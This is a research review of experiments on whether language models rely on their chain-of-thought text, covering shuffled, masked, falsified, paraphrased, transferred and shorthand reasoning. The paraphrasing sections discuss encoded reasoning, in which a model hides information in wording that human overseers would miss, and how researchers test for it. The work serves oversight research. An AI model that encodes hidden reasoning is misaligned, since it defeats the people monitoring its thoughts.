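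Models don't need special training in reasoning to read a shuffled chain. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo trained only to predict text, before any chat or reasoning training. On AIME, it scored 78.7% with shuffled lines and 78.3% with shuffled words, almost exactly the same as the finished model. They conclude that the tolerance for shuffling comes from this early training. The two versions differed more on programming problems. With the words shuffled within each line, the early version scored 35.0% and the finished one 3.9%.

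### Reading the answer or working it out

A finished chain usually states the answer, so a model may do well with a shuffled chain just by finding the answer in it. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this by replacing characters with black squares in GPT-OSS-120B's chains for AIME 2025. In some tests they also shuffled the lines or removed the question from the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy. Hiding the answer means replacing every occurrence of it in the chain.

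| What the squares hide | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Lines in order, no question | Lines shuffled, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| The answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| All digits, including the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer 92.8% of the time when the letters were hidden and the question was removed, leaving only a list of numbers and symbols. Since it was given no description of the problem, it must have picked the answer out of the list. Accuracy fell to 54.0% when the lines were shuffled, so their order helped it find the answer.

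Hiding the letters did not lower accuracy as long as the answer was visible and the model had either the question or the original line order. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prose in a mathematical chain is redundant. But when the answer was hidden, hiding the letters as well lowered accuracy by another 5 points with the lines in order and 20 points with the lines shuffled. Without the question, it lowered accuracy by 45 points even with the lines in order. Line order also mattered more when both the letters and the answer were hidden. The words and their order therefore carry information, but a model needs little of it when it can copy the answer.

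Hiding only the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, leaving a retained share of 79%. The model must have worked out most of the hidden answers from the remaining text, but this may have taken very little computation. In the sample chain, hiding 70 leaves "the required sum is 21+49", and a large model can do that addition in a single forward pass.

The squares may also have revealed some information, because they preserve the length of each word and show where the answer was. Accuracy was 68.1% when the researchers covered the letters and the answer with squares, and 58.7% when they deleted them.

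Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. This alone doesn't show that the intermediate numbers matter, because AIME answers are integers, so hiding the digits also hides the answer. Hiding only the answer gave 73.3% accuracy, so the further drop to 0% comes from hiding the other numbers. But these include numbers from the very end of the chain, such as 21 and 49, so the result doesn't show how much the earlier steps contribute.

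He and colleagues tested how much repeating the answer matters. They trained small transformers on the A5 task, which involves combining a list of rearrangements, and had them write the running results followed by many copies of the final one. On lists of 32 elements, models of 12 designs scored between 69% and 100% after the tokens in their finished chains were shuffled, because the answer was still the most common token. Without the copies, a shuffled chain no longer revealed the answer. The models trained with the copies still fell to chance when filler or random tokens replaced the chain, so a model can depend completely on its chain and still do well when the finished chain is out of order.

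For the same reason, these results only weakly support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models might one day write the steps of a chain in parallel. They acknowledge that they tested only how models extract an answer. The steps of the original chains were written in sequence, so each could build on the ones before.

### False answers and altered results

Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS-120B's chains, up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 91.3%, which suggests that the model doesn't simply choose the number that appears most often. When they also shuffled the lines, accuracy fell gradually from 90.9% without false answers to 86.3% with the most. That drop is small enough to be partly chance, but it is consistent with the model using the order of the text to tell its own conclusion from an inserted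 one.

In earlier experiments, errors had a much larger effect. Lanham and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one sentence of a chain so that it contained a mistake. The original model then continued from that sentence and gave an answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose 4.67%, the closest option below 6%.

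Lanham and colleagues used the same area over the curve as in their truncation experiments to measure how often the answer changed. The value was 0.52 on the algebra problems in AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.21 on MMLU and 0.07 on the easy half of ARC. It was higher than under truncation on all eight tasks.

As in the truncation tests, a changed answer isn't always a worse one. The model also wrote the rest of the chain again, choosing words with some randomness, which could change an answer even without a mistake. The rewritten sentence contained a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time or a little more. The results show that the model used what it had written, but not how much the mistakes lowered accuracy.

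In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed the results at the end of a calculation. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, making the product 159,973,389,714,262, and gave the model the question with the altered chain as its earlier thinking. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and got every partial sum right, but when it added the last two numbers, it wrote down the false product.

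Each response received a score from 0.5, if the model rejected the false digits, to 1, if it adopted all of them. On word problems with large numbers, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, so they adopted the false digit every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, equivalent to adopting it in about one problem in three, and o3-mini scored 0.50 and never adopted it. Even when the prompt stated that the earlier reasoning was wrong, Kimi and Doubao adopted the false digit in every case.

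These figures come from only six word problems, because people had to check the outputs by hand. On three of them, DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer. The result shows that such errors can mislead reasoning models, but the rates are very uncertain.

Chen and colleagues may have found that false answers had so little effect because they left the true answer in place, while Cui and colleagues replaced it and Lanham and colleagues made the model continue from the mistake. The masking results fit this explanation, since hiding the true answer lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 18 points and adding false ones did not lower it.

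The kind of error also matters. The number 123 was unrelated to the calculations around it, but a product with one wrong digit looks right unless someone checks the whole calculation. Cui and colleagues found that models detected larger changes more often. In one case, a model detected a $3,000 difference between its own total and the supplied one, and kept its own.

The opportunity to reason again is unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues forced an immediate answer, while Cui and colleagues let models recalculate everything, which should have made errors easier to catch. But those models often reasoned for much less time than they had on the original problem. An experiment that put a nearly correct false answer beside the true one in one condition, and in place of the true one in another, would separate these explanations.

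### Training on damaged chains

Training on damaged chains of thought tests what a model learns to write, and in these tests the order of the steps matters a lot, at least for pretrained language models.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematical chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They also fine-tuned it on damaged versions of this training set, some with errors inside the steps and others with steps out of order, missing or replaced by steps from other problems. At test time, each model wrote its own chain as usual. The last column of the table averages scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other sets of competition problems.

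| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct chains | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Chains that end in a wrong answer | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
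| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling the steps removed the entire benefit of the training. The model still wrote long chains with many reasoning words, but more than 92% of the chains began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other problems wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". These models had learned the style of reasoning without the connections between steps.

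Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain matters and that the content of its steps has little effect. Their figures support the claim about structure better than the one about content. Correct chains raised the average by 9.6 points, and chains with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, about a third less. That difference could easily be chance, because three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. A chain that ends in a wrong answer may also contain mostly correct steps. Replacing 70% of the digits removed nearly half the gain, and replacing all of them left the model almost useless, so the content can't be arbitrary.

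Cui and colleagues see their altered endings as partly contradicting this conclusion. In their addition problems, the average score for adopting false digits was 0.875 with the original structure. It fell to 0.75 when they inserted unrelated reasoning, and to 0.5, meaning that no model was misled, when they deleted the passages where the model reflects on its work. So in their tests a false result did harm, and changing the structure reduced it. Both findings can be true, because Cui and colleagues showed false results to models that had finished training, while Li and colleagues changed what a model learned from. Deleting the reflections may also have removed places where the chain repeated or endorsed the false result.

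Experiments with mazes challenge the idea that a chain must relate to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, most of the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The trace lists each cell when the search reaches it and again when the search finishes with it, so a program can check every entry.

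For some models, the researchers swapped the search traces between mazes in the training data, so each maze came with a correct solution but the trace of an unrelated maze. On new mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained on solutions alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time. A model trained on correct traces scored 79.9%. One trained on swapped traces scored 83.3%, though none of the traces it wrote was valid.

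The difference was larger for a second type of maze, which allows loops. The model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% on these mazes, and the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model.

Correct solutions didn't always come with valid traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on harder mazes than those in its training set, it solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those solutions had a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes with loops, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

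*State over Tokens* (2025) could explain how an invalid trace might still hold useful information. It treats reasoning tokens as a store for the state of a computation, which the model carries from one forward pass to the next, and distinguishes this role from the tokens' meaning as English text. This explanation fits the models after reinforcement learning better than the original swapped-trace model, because training on traces from unrelated mazes did not favour traces that carry information about the maze being solved.

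The swapped traces may instead have worked like filler, which can help small transformers on tasks that split into parallel parts. Replacing the traces with equally long strings of dots would help decide between these explanations. The answer in this task is also a long list of moves, and each move takes at least one forward pass, so even the model trained on solutions alone did not have to solve the maze in a single pass. The results are therefore poor evidence about problems with a short numerical answer.

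The maze results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose model got worse when it trained on steps from other problems. But Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, each of which was still a coherent search, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems in one chain. The models also differed in what they could do before this training. The maze models started with no ability, while Li and colleagues' model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could already solve more than half of the test problems with its usual short chains, and training on incoherent text may have damaged that ability.

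Another maze experiment suggests that consistency matters. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy at first fell as the proportion of swapped traces rose, then recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on a mixture may learn to rely on traces that are often wrong, whereas one trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them and find the path from the maze itself.

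## Rewriting the reasoning in other words

Unlike shuffling and masking, which damage a chain of thought, a good paraphrase keeps its stated meaning and changes only the wording. If accuracy depends on the meaning, a model should do about as well with a paraphrase as with the original. If accuracy falls, part of the reasoning gain may have come from details that a human reader would ignore, such as punctuation or the choice between two synonyms.

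A model might write a numbered list whenever an earlier result was even and a bulleted list whenever it was odd, then use the list style to recover that fact ten lines later. A reader would see only a formatting choice. A paraphrase that turned both kinds of list into ordinary sentences would destroy the information, and the later step would fail. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. Lanham and colleagues describe two ways training could produce it. Rewarding correct answers while favouring short ones could lead a model to pack more information into fewer words, and penalising certain kinds of reasoning could lead it to disguise them.

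### Rewording the start of a chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing the start of a chain of thought and letting the model finish it. They had a chat model write 100 chains for each question, then told the same model to reword the first sentence, the first two, and so on, keeping exactly the same information. They left the question out of the rewording prompt so that the model would not steer the text towards the right answer.

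One example compares light and sound. In the original chain, the model lists several differences, concludes that the only similarity is that both are waves, and chooses option C. The paraphrase keeps the differences and the point about waves, but leaves out the letter C and the word "only". The paraphrases therefore lost some content as well as the original wording.

Even so, accuracy closely matched that of the original chains on almost all of the eight tasks, however many sentences the model had reworded. As in the filler tests, the algebra problems in AQuA provide the best evidence, because AQuA was the only task where the chain raised accuracy by much.

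The researchers also counted how often the model gave the same answer as it had with the original chain. On most tasks, this agreement rose smoothly as the paraphrased part got longer. If the wording carried a code, agreement should have stayed flat or fallen, because a paraphrase that stopped partway would garble the message and the model would have to redo the lost reasoning.

AQuA and LogiQA were partial exceptions, as agreement stayed flatter over the early sentences in six-sentence chains. Lanham and colleagues argue that any code in these chains was not an important source of accuracy, since accuracy hardly changed. But AQuA is also the one task with a large gain from chain of thought, so a code would matter most there.

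A simpler explanation for the flat stretch on AQuA is that the early sentences might not have determined the answer in any wording. In the truncation tests, the model's answer to these problems rarely settled until late in the chain. Researchers could test this explanation by having the model continue from the same early sentences in their original wording and checking whether agreement is just as flat.

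### Training on paraphrased chains

A reasoning model has much more room for a code in its text than a chat model that writes four sentences. In 2025, researchers looked for encoded reasoning in an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic.

The researchers collected 10,000 of the checkpoint's chains that led to correct answers on mathematics problems, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, one on the original chains and the other on the paraphrases. The base model is the version before any chat or reasoning training. At test time, each copy wrote its own entire chain in the style it had learned. The researchers measured accuracy on MATH with 1,500 samples.

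The training makes the paraphrased style familiar to each model. Each model also has to write a new chain for each test problem, so it can't copy the answer from a finished chain.

The paraphraser had to follow fixed formatting rules, which removed some of the original stylistic choices. Some randomness in its word sampling varied others. The researchers discarded both versions if a paraphrase was more than 25% shorter or longer than the original, which affected about one chain in ten.

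In one sample, the original chain correctly gives csc 330° as −2, then continues with "Actually, hang on" and a check of the calculation. The paraphrase keeps the equations but replaces that phrase with "This is wrong". So the paraphrases sometimes introduced false statements, which should have made it harder for the second copy to match the first.

The table compares each version with the same base model trained on original chains.

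| What the model learned to write before the answer | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of whole chains | nearly the same |
| Paraphrases made in separate chunks | slightly lower |
| Chains with 5% of the words removed | slightly lower |
| Chains with 20% of the words removed | much lower |
| Numbers from 1 to 3,000 | much lower |
| Nothing | more than 50 points lower |

The last two rows show that the base model needed the reasoning text, since neither answering directly nor computing over thousands of extra tokens was a good substitute for it.

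In the chunked version, the paraphraser worked on pieces of a chain and followed a slightly different prompt. The style was less consistent, which may have made it harder to learn. Chunking may also have disrupted a hidden pattern more thoroughly. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The conditions also differ because the researchers didn't remove chunked paraphrases of unusual length.

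The researchers repeated the main comparison with four weaker base models. All four reached much lower accuracy than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but training each one on paraphrased chains instead of the originals made little difference.

Only one of the weaker models was tested with words removed at random. Its accuracy fell, but that result is ambiguous because removing words damages ordinary sentences and should also damage a fragile code. Removing words from paraphrases had about the same effect as removing them from the originals, which is more informative. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, accuracy should have fallen more with the originals.

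### How much hidden reasoning the result allows

The original chains may have contained a code despite the near-equal accuracy, because a paraphrase may preserve one. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted list and every bulleted list into a table, the two cases remain distinct, and a model can learn the new version of the code. Turning both into bulleted lists or choosing a style at random would remove the distinction. The formatting rules and random sampling in the Claude experiment probably removed some hidden patterns, but nobody measured how many.

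One of the researchers gave a rough upper bound. It assumes that the paraphrases broke at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning, and that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the link that breaks. The full effect of the code is then at most five times the observed loss:

0.20 × (points due to the code) ≤ observed loss

The researcher put the bound at about 7 points, which is five times the observed loss, so the observed loss was about 1.4 points. The full chain added more than 50 points, so most of the gain would come from something other than the code. Going by the observed loss, the paraphrases kept about 97% of the reasoning gain.

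The bound of 7 is less certain than it looks. With 1,500 independent samples in each condition, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 1.8 points, so the result is still compatible with a true loss of 4 or 5 points. The researcher said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because multiplying it by five gives 25 points, around half of the gain.

The assumption of proportional loss may also be wrong, because a code that repeats its message several times could lose 20% of its signals without any effect on accuracy. The researcher acknowledged the related possibility that a small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the gain, in which case the remaining text could carry a code with little effect on accuracy.

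Another objection is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as its successor and preserved it, though the researcher considered this very unlikely. The checkpoint could also write long chains of thought, so it was under little pressure to compress its reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence about models that must keep their reasoning short.

Training a new model on paraphrased reasoning may hide the importance of a code in the original text. The code could have helped the original model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and the new model might then learn those methods from the paraphrases without the code. It would still be surprising if a code were useful enough to emerge during training but unnecessary for high accuracy afterwards.

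A model trained on altered chains may also find another way to the answer, as in the maze experiments. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on grade-school math problems paired with chains from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training, although they never wrote a valid chain. The poor results with counting and empty chains in the Claude experiment make this explanation less likely there, but don't rule it out.

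Paraphrasing can detect at least some codes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a paraphrase test to a model that researchers had trained to encode its reasoning. The test gave consistently negative values with every paraphrasing method used. A code that emerges during reinforcement learning may be harder to remove than one that researchers designed.

A large loss would also be ambiguous, because rewriting can make a chain harder to learn from even if it contains no code. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to cause such a loss so that companies could show users a model's reasoning without letting competitors train on it. They looked for changes that would disrupt training but barely bother readers.

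The rewriting removed conversational phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from each chain and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. Readers can easily follow this order, which is common in mathematics books. But a model that writes this way has to produce each conclusion before it has written the steps, so it must do more of the computation in a few forward passes.

The conversational phrases matter for a different reason. During fine-tuning, a token changes the model's parameters more if the model gave it a low probability. The models being trained gave phrases such as "Hmm" unusually low probabilities, so these phrases strongly influenced training even though they carried little information about the problem.

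A 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.17% on AIME 2024 when trained on the original chains and 46.88% when trained on the rewritten ones, a loss of 7.3 points, or about two of the 30 problems. To check that the rewriting preserved information, Ding and colleagues collected 31 questionnaires, in which most participants judged the original and rewritten chains to be similarly informative. The rewriting went beyond ordinary paraphrasing because it changed the order of the reasoning. Still, a loss of this size in the Claude experiment would not have been enough to establish that the chains contained a code.

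### Rewording while the model reasons

Another approach is to paraphrase each paragraph as soon as the model writes it. The model then continues from the paraphrase, so any code in the original wording is lost before it can affect the next step. This tests the model without first training it on the new wording.

The interruptions may lower accuracy by themselves. In an exploratory test that accompanied the Claude experiment, accuracy on MATH fell by 7% when the model was asked to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing. A loss after paraphrasing the blocks could therefore come from the division into blocks, the unfamiliar style or the removal of a code. Testing the same blocks without paraphrasing would isolate the effect of dividing the text, but not that of the unfamiliar style.

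One proposed solution is to train the model while another model repeatedly paraphrases its reasoning, so that the model being trained gets used to the interruptions. But it might learn a new code that survives the paraphrasing.

Few studies reword a chain of thought during generation and then measure accuracy, and evidence on science questions is especially scarce. The most extensive study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved.

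The researchers stopped each chain after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and changed it in one of seven ways. In the paraphrase condition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote everything up to that point. The other changes affected only the current step and included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical statement and a correct step by another model. The original model then continued the chain eight times, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if at least five answers were correct.

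The models usually recovered from all of these changes. But in mathematics, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the other changes, including those meant to mislead the model. In science, irrelevant insertions lowered accuracy the most, and paraphrasing caused smaller drops in some models.

The science problems came from SciBench, a set of college-level problems, and JEEBench, which uses questions from India's engineering entrance examination. Many require calculation, so the results may not apply to questions that depend mainly on knowledge. All nine models could solve every problem selected, so the results also don't show how paraphrasing affects a model at the limit of its ability.

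Von Recum and colleagues attribute the losses to fewer expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains questioned the reasoning so far, compared with only 7% in the paraphrased text and about 8% in what the models wrote after it. Doubt became more frequent after the other changes, when the models often wrote "Wait", identified the problem and returned to the question.

Paraphrasing also led seven of the nine models to write chains that were 22% to 62% shorter on average, while the other two wrote much longer ones. The averages exclude text the researchers inserted. If that includes the paraphrased part, some of the shortening may be automatic. But this can't explain the result for the earliest paraphrases, which covered only a tenth of the chain, because four of the five models tested on them wrote chains about 60% shorter.

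To test how much doubt matters, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change to the reasoning on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems solved by 3.0 points when the paraphrase covered the first tenth of the chain, but by only 0.2 points when it covered nine tenths. After a correct step by another model, "Wait" added at most 0.6 points. These results fit the idea that paraphrasing removes a useful habit of checking, but the effect is small, and "Wait" may help simply by making the model reason for longer.

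The paraphrases may also have lost some of the reasoning, as well as expressions of doubt. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with their originals and judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Some of the paraphrases in mathematics and logic had left out details of the argument. This could account for part of the drop in accuracy in mathematics, although a model can often repair a faulty step.

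The instructions also required the paraphraser to stop before the final answer if the chain had already reached it. The other changes replaced or added to only one step, so an answer stated earlier in the chain would still be there. Because paraphrasing changed more of the chain and sometimes removed the answer, its lower scores are hard to attribute to style alone.

Models may react to a paraphrase without being able to report it. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers that the layers compute as they process text. The classifiers distinguished paraphrased from original reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the activations clearly reflect the difference in style.

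By contrast, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models were poor at reporting such changes. They tested four large reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. In half the cases, they paraphrased the first half of the chain, replaced it with another model's reasoning or inserted an irrelevant step. They warned the models that someone might have altered the text and asked them to point out any changes as they continued.

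The models' judgements were usually not significantly better than chance. In another test on MMLU-Pro, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step was a paraphrase and asked which one. Each of the four models found it less than 10% of the time. They found an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

If paraphrasing lowers accuracy, it is therefore probably not because models recognise the interference and comment on it. A change in style can still affect the next words even if the model doesn't recognise the change. The experiment measured only how well models detect changes, so it doesn't show whether paraphrasing lowers accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

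### Continuing another model's reasoning

Having a different model finish a chain of thought also tests whether the chain's useful content depends on a private code, meaning signals that only the model that wrote it can interpret. If it does, that model should do better continuing its own reasoning than continuing an equally good chain by another model.

Von Recum and colleagues edited chains of thought at 30% of their length, then exchanged them between three of their models. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-8B are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least five correct answers out of eight.

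| Model that began the chain | Finished by DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Finished by DeepSeek-R1-8B | Finished by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 65.3 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.5 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1 | 93.8 | 99.3 |

The result depended mainly on which model finished the chain. The two smaller models gained no clear advantage from their own wording. The smallest did slightly worse with its own beginnings than with those of the other two models, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well with its own and QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B did best with its own beginnings, but these may just have contained better reasoning. A strong model could also start the problem again, because it still had 70% of the chain to write, so the experiment is only a weak test for a code.

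In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu (2025) stopped mathematical reasoning chains by Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B at an early, middle or late stage and had smaller models from the same family or the other family continue them. The combined chains often preserved final accuracy and sometimes improved it.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguished copying an answer from continuing the reasoning. They gave chains of thought from three stronger models to four weaker ones, a tenth at a time. At each stage, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. The questions came from AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about which properties belong to which person or object.

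With the complete chain, the weaker models almost matched the stronger ones, with average differences of 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. On AIME, the weaker models were mostly copying the answer from the chain. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the correct answer had appeared in the text.

When they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before that point. This suggests that one model can build on another's unfinished reasoning, even if different developers trained them. But the figure overstates how much the other model's text helped, because the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the AIME problems with their own chains.

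ZebraLogic gives clearer evidence that partial reasoning is useful, because its answers have many parts. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, they first got the whole puzzle right after an average of 83% of the parts had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, the average fell to 38%.

MMLU-Pro is a less informative test of whether reasoning can pass from one model to another, because the weaker models could answer many of its questions from their own knowledge. Even when they had to answer immediately, 64% of their first correct answers came before the borrowed chain had stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues also found clear differences between the weaker models before those models had seen any of the chain, and the differences persisted through much of it.

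## Reasoning written in shorthand, another language or a code

A paraphrased chain of thought is still ordinary prose, but models can also write their steps as clipped notes, in a language other than English, or in a form that people can't follow. The effect on accuracy depends on whether someone converts the chain after the model finishes it or the model has to reason in the new form from the start.

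Suppose a model writes a chain of thought that adds 17 and 34 to get 51, then doubles that to get 102. If someone converts the finished chain to Roman numerals, the model only has to read CII at the end. To reason in Roman numerals, it must write LI, read it back, double it and write CII, and a mistake at any step can make all the later ones wrong.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated finished chains from Swahili and Telugu into English and gave them back to a model, which usually answered more accurately than with the originals. The model seems to read English reasoning better, though the translation may also have repaired some mistakes. The test doesn't measure how well a model can work out a new problem in Swahili.

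### Drafts with a few words per step

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step in at most five words per step. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. An ordinary chain of thought solves it in six numbered sentences, while the draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. The prompts for the first two rows included worked examples in the required style.

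| Model | Worked examples | Answer only | Full chain | Draft | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 53.3 | 95.4 (205) | 91.1 (44) | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 64.6 | 95.8 (190) | 91.4 (40) | 86% |
| GPT-4o | no | 56.9 | 94.8 (278) | 84.4 (76) | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 61.9 | 90.4 (249) | 65.5 (74) | 13% |

With worked examples, both models kept most of the gain from reasoning while writing about a fifth as much. Without them, Claude was barely more accurate than when it answered immediately, even though its drafts were almost twice as long as those it wrote with examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that such drafts are rare in training data, so models need examples to write useful ones.

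Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, kept between 63% and 73% of the gain. Their accuracy was 8 to 27 points lower than with a full chain, so drafting was a much worse trade-off for them.

Drafts did at least as well as full chains on some easier tasks. When judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, GPT-4o scored 90.0% with no reasoning, 95.9% with a full chain and 98.3% with a draft. Both GPT-4o and Claude solved every coin-flip problem with either a draft or a full chain. But these problems had only four flips, and GPT-4o already solved 73% of them and Claude 85% without writing any steps.

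### Length against form

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared many kinds of shorthand on the same questions. They gave five chat models 31 instructions, such as to be concise, to ignore grammar or to stay under a word limit. The questions were MATH-500, 500 problems from GSM8K and 500 mathematics problems from MMLU-Pro.

The next table shows percent accuracy on the MMLU-Pro problems, again with average output tokens in brackets.

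| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.8 (9) | 32.4 (6) | 48.2 (7) | 42.6 (20) |
| Think step by step | 80.8 (585) | 75.0 (506) | 80.8 (324) | 74.4 (551) |
| Be concise | 80.4 (415) | 74.8 (418) | 78.2 (227) | 76.6 (442) |
| Only numbers or equations | 79.4 (221) | 68.8 (189) | 76.6 (130) | 63.4 (304) |
| No proper grammar | 78.8 (189) | 61.0 (119) | 76.8 (172) | 68.4 (217) |
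| Abbreviate words | 74.2 (275) | 56.6 (259) | 77.2 (220) | 70.2 (327) |

GPT-4o kept 96% of its accuracy gain from reasoning when it wrote only numbers or equations and 95% when it wrote without proper grammar, using less than 40% of the tokens. These shares have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so GPT-4o may have lost none of the gain. Chen and colleagues had found that a model didn't need the letters in a finished mathematical chain. Here, GPT-4o had to write each step in the reduced form and build on it, which is much better evidence that it didn't need full sentences.

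The weaker models lost more of their gain. GPT-4o mini kept 85% of its gain with numbers and equations but only 57% with abbreviated words, whereas Llama kept 65% with numbers and equations and 87% with abbreviated words.

Abbreviating words also saved fewer tokens than ignoring grammar did for all four models in the table. A common word is often a single token, while an unusual abbreviation may take several, so text with fewer letters doesn't necessarily have fewer tokens.

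Lee and colleagues conclude that a chain's length matters far more than its form. When they plotted accuracy against length, the results for nearly all the instructions fell on the same curve, including those that limited words, letters or steps or asked for Chinese.

On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly every one that led to fewer. For each model and question, Lee and colleagues chose the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These thresholds correctly classified between 90% and 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

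That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each threshold was chosen using the same 31 answers it was then tested on. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also fits some threshold perfectly. Many GSM8K questions were probably of this kind, since the stronger models scored above 95% with most of the instructions.

There are also clear exceptions to the common curve. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini scored 92.0% with numbers and equations in 77 tokens, but 72.8% with abbreviated words in 121 tokens. Claude's scores also differed widely at similar lengths. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, its drafts averaged 74 tokens without worked examples, and it scored 65.5% on GSM8K. When Lee and colleagues asked for only numbers or equations, also without examples, Claude averaged 66 tokens and scored 96.0%. The tests may have used different versions of the model, but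 a gap of 30 points is too large for length to explain.

The length of the reasoning therefore seems to matter most when it is in a form the model already writes well. An unfamiliar form can lower accuracy much more than its length would suggest.

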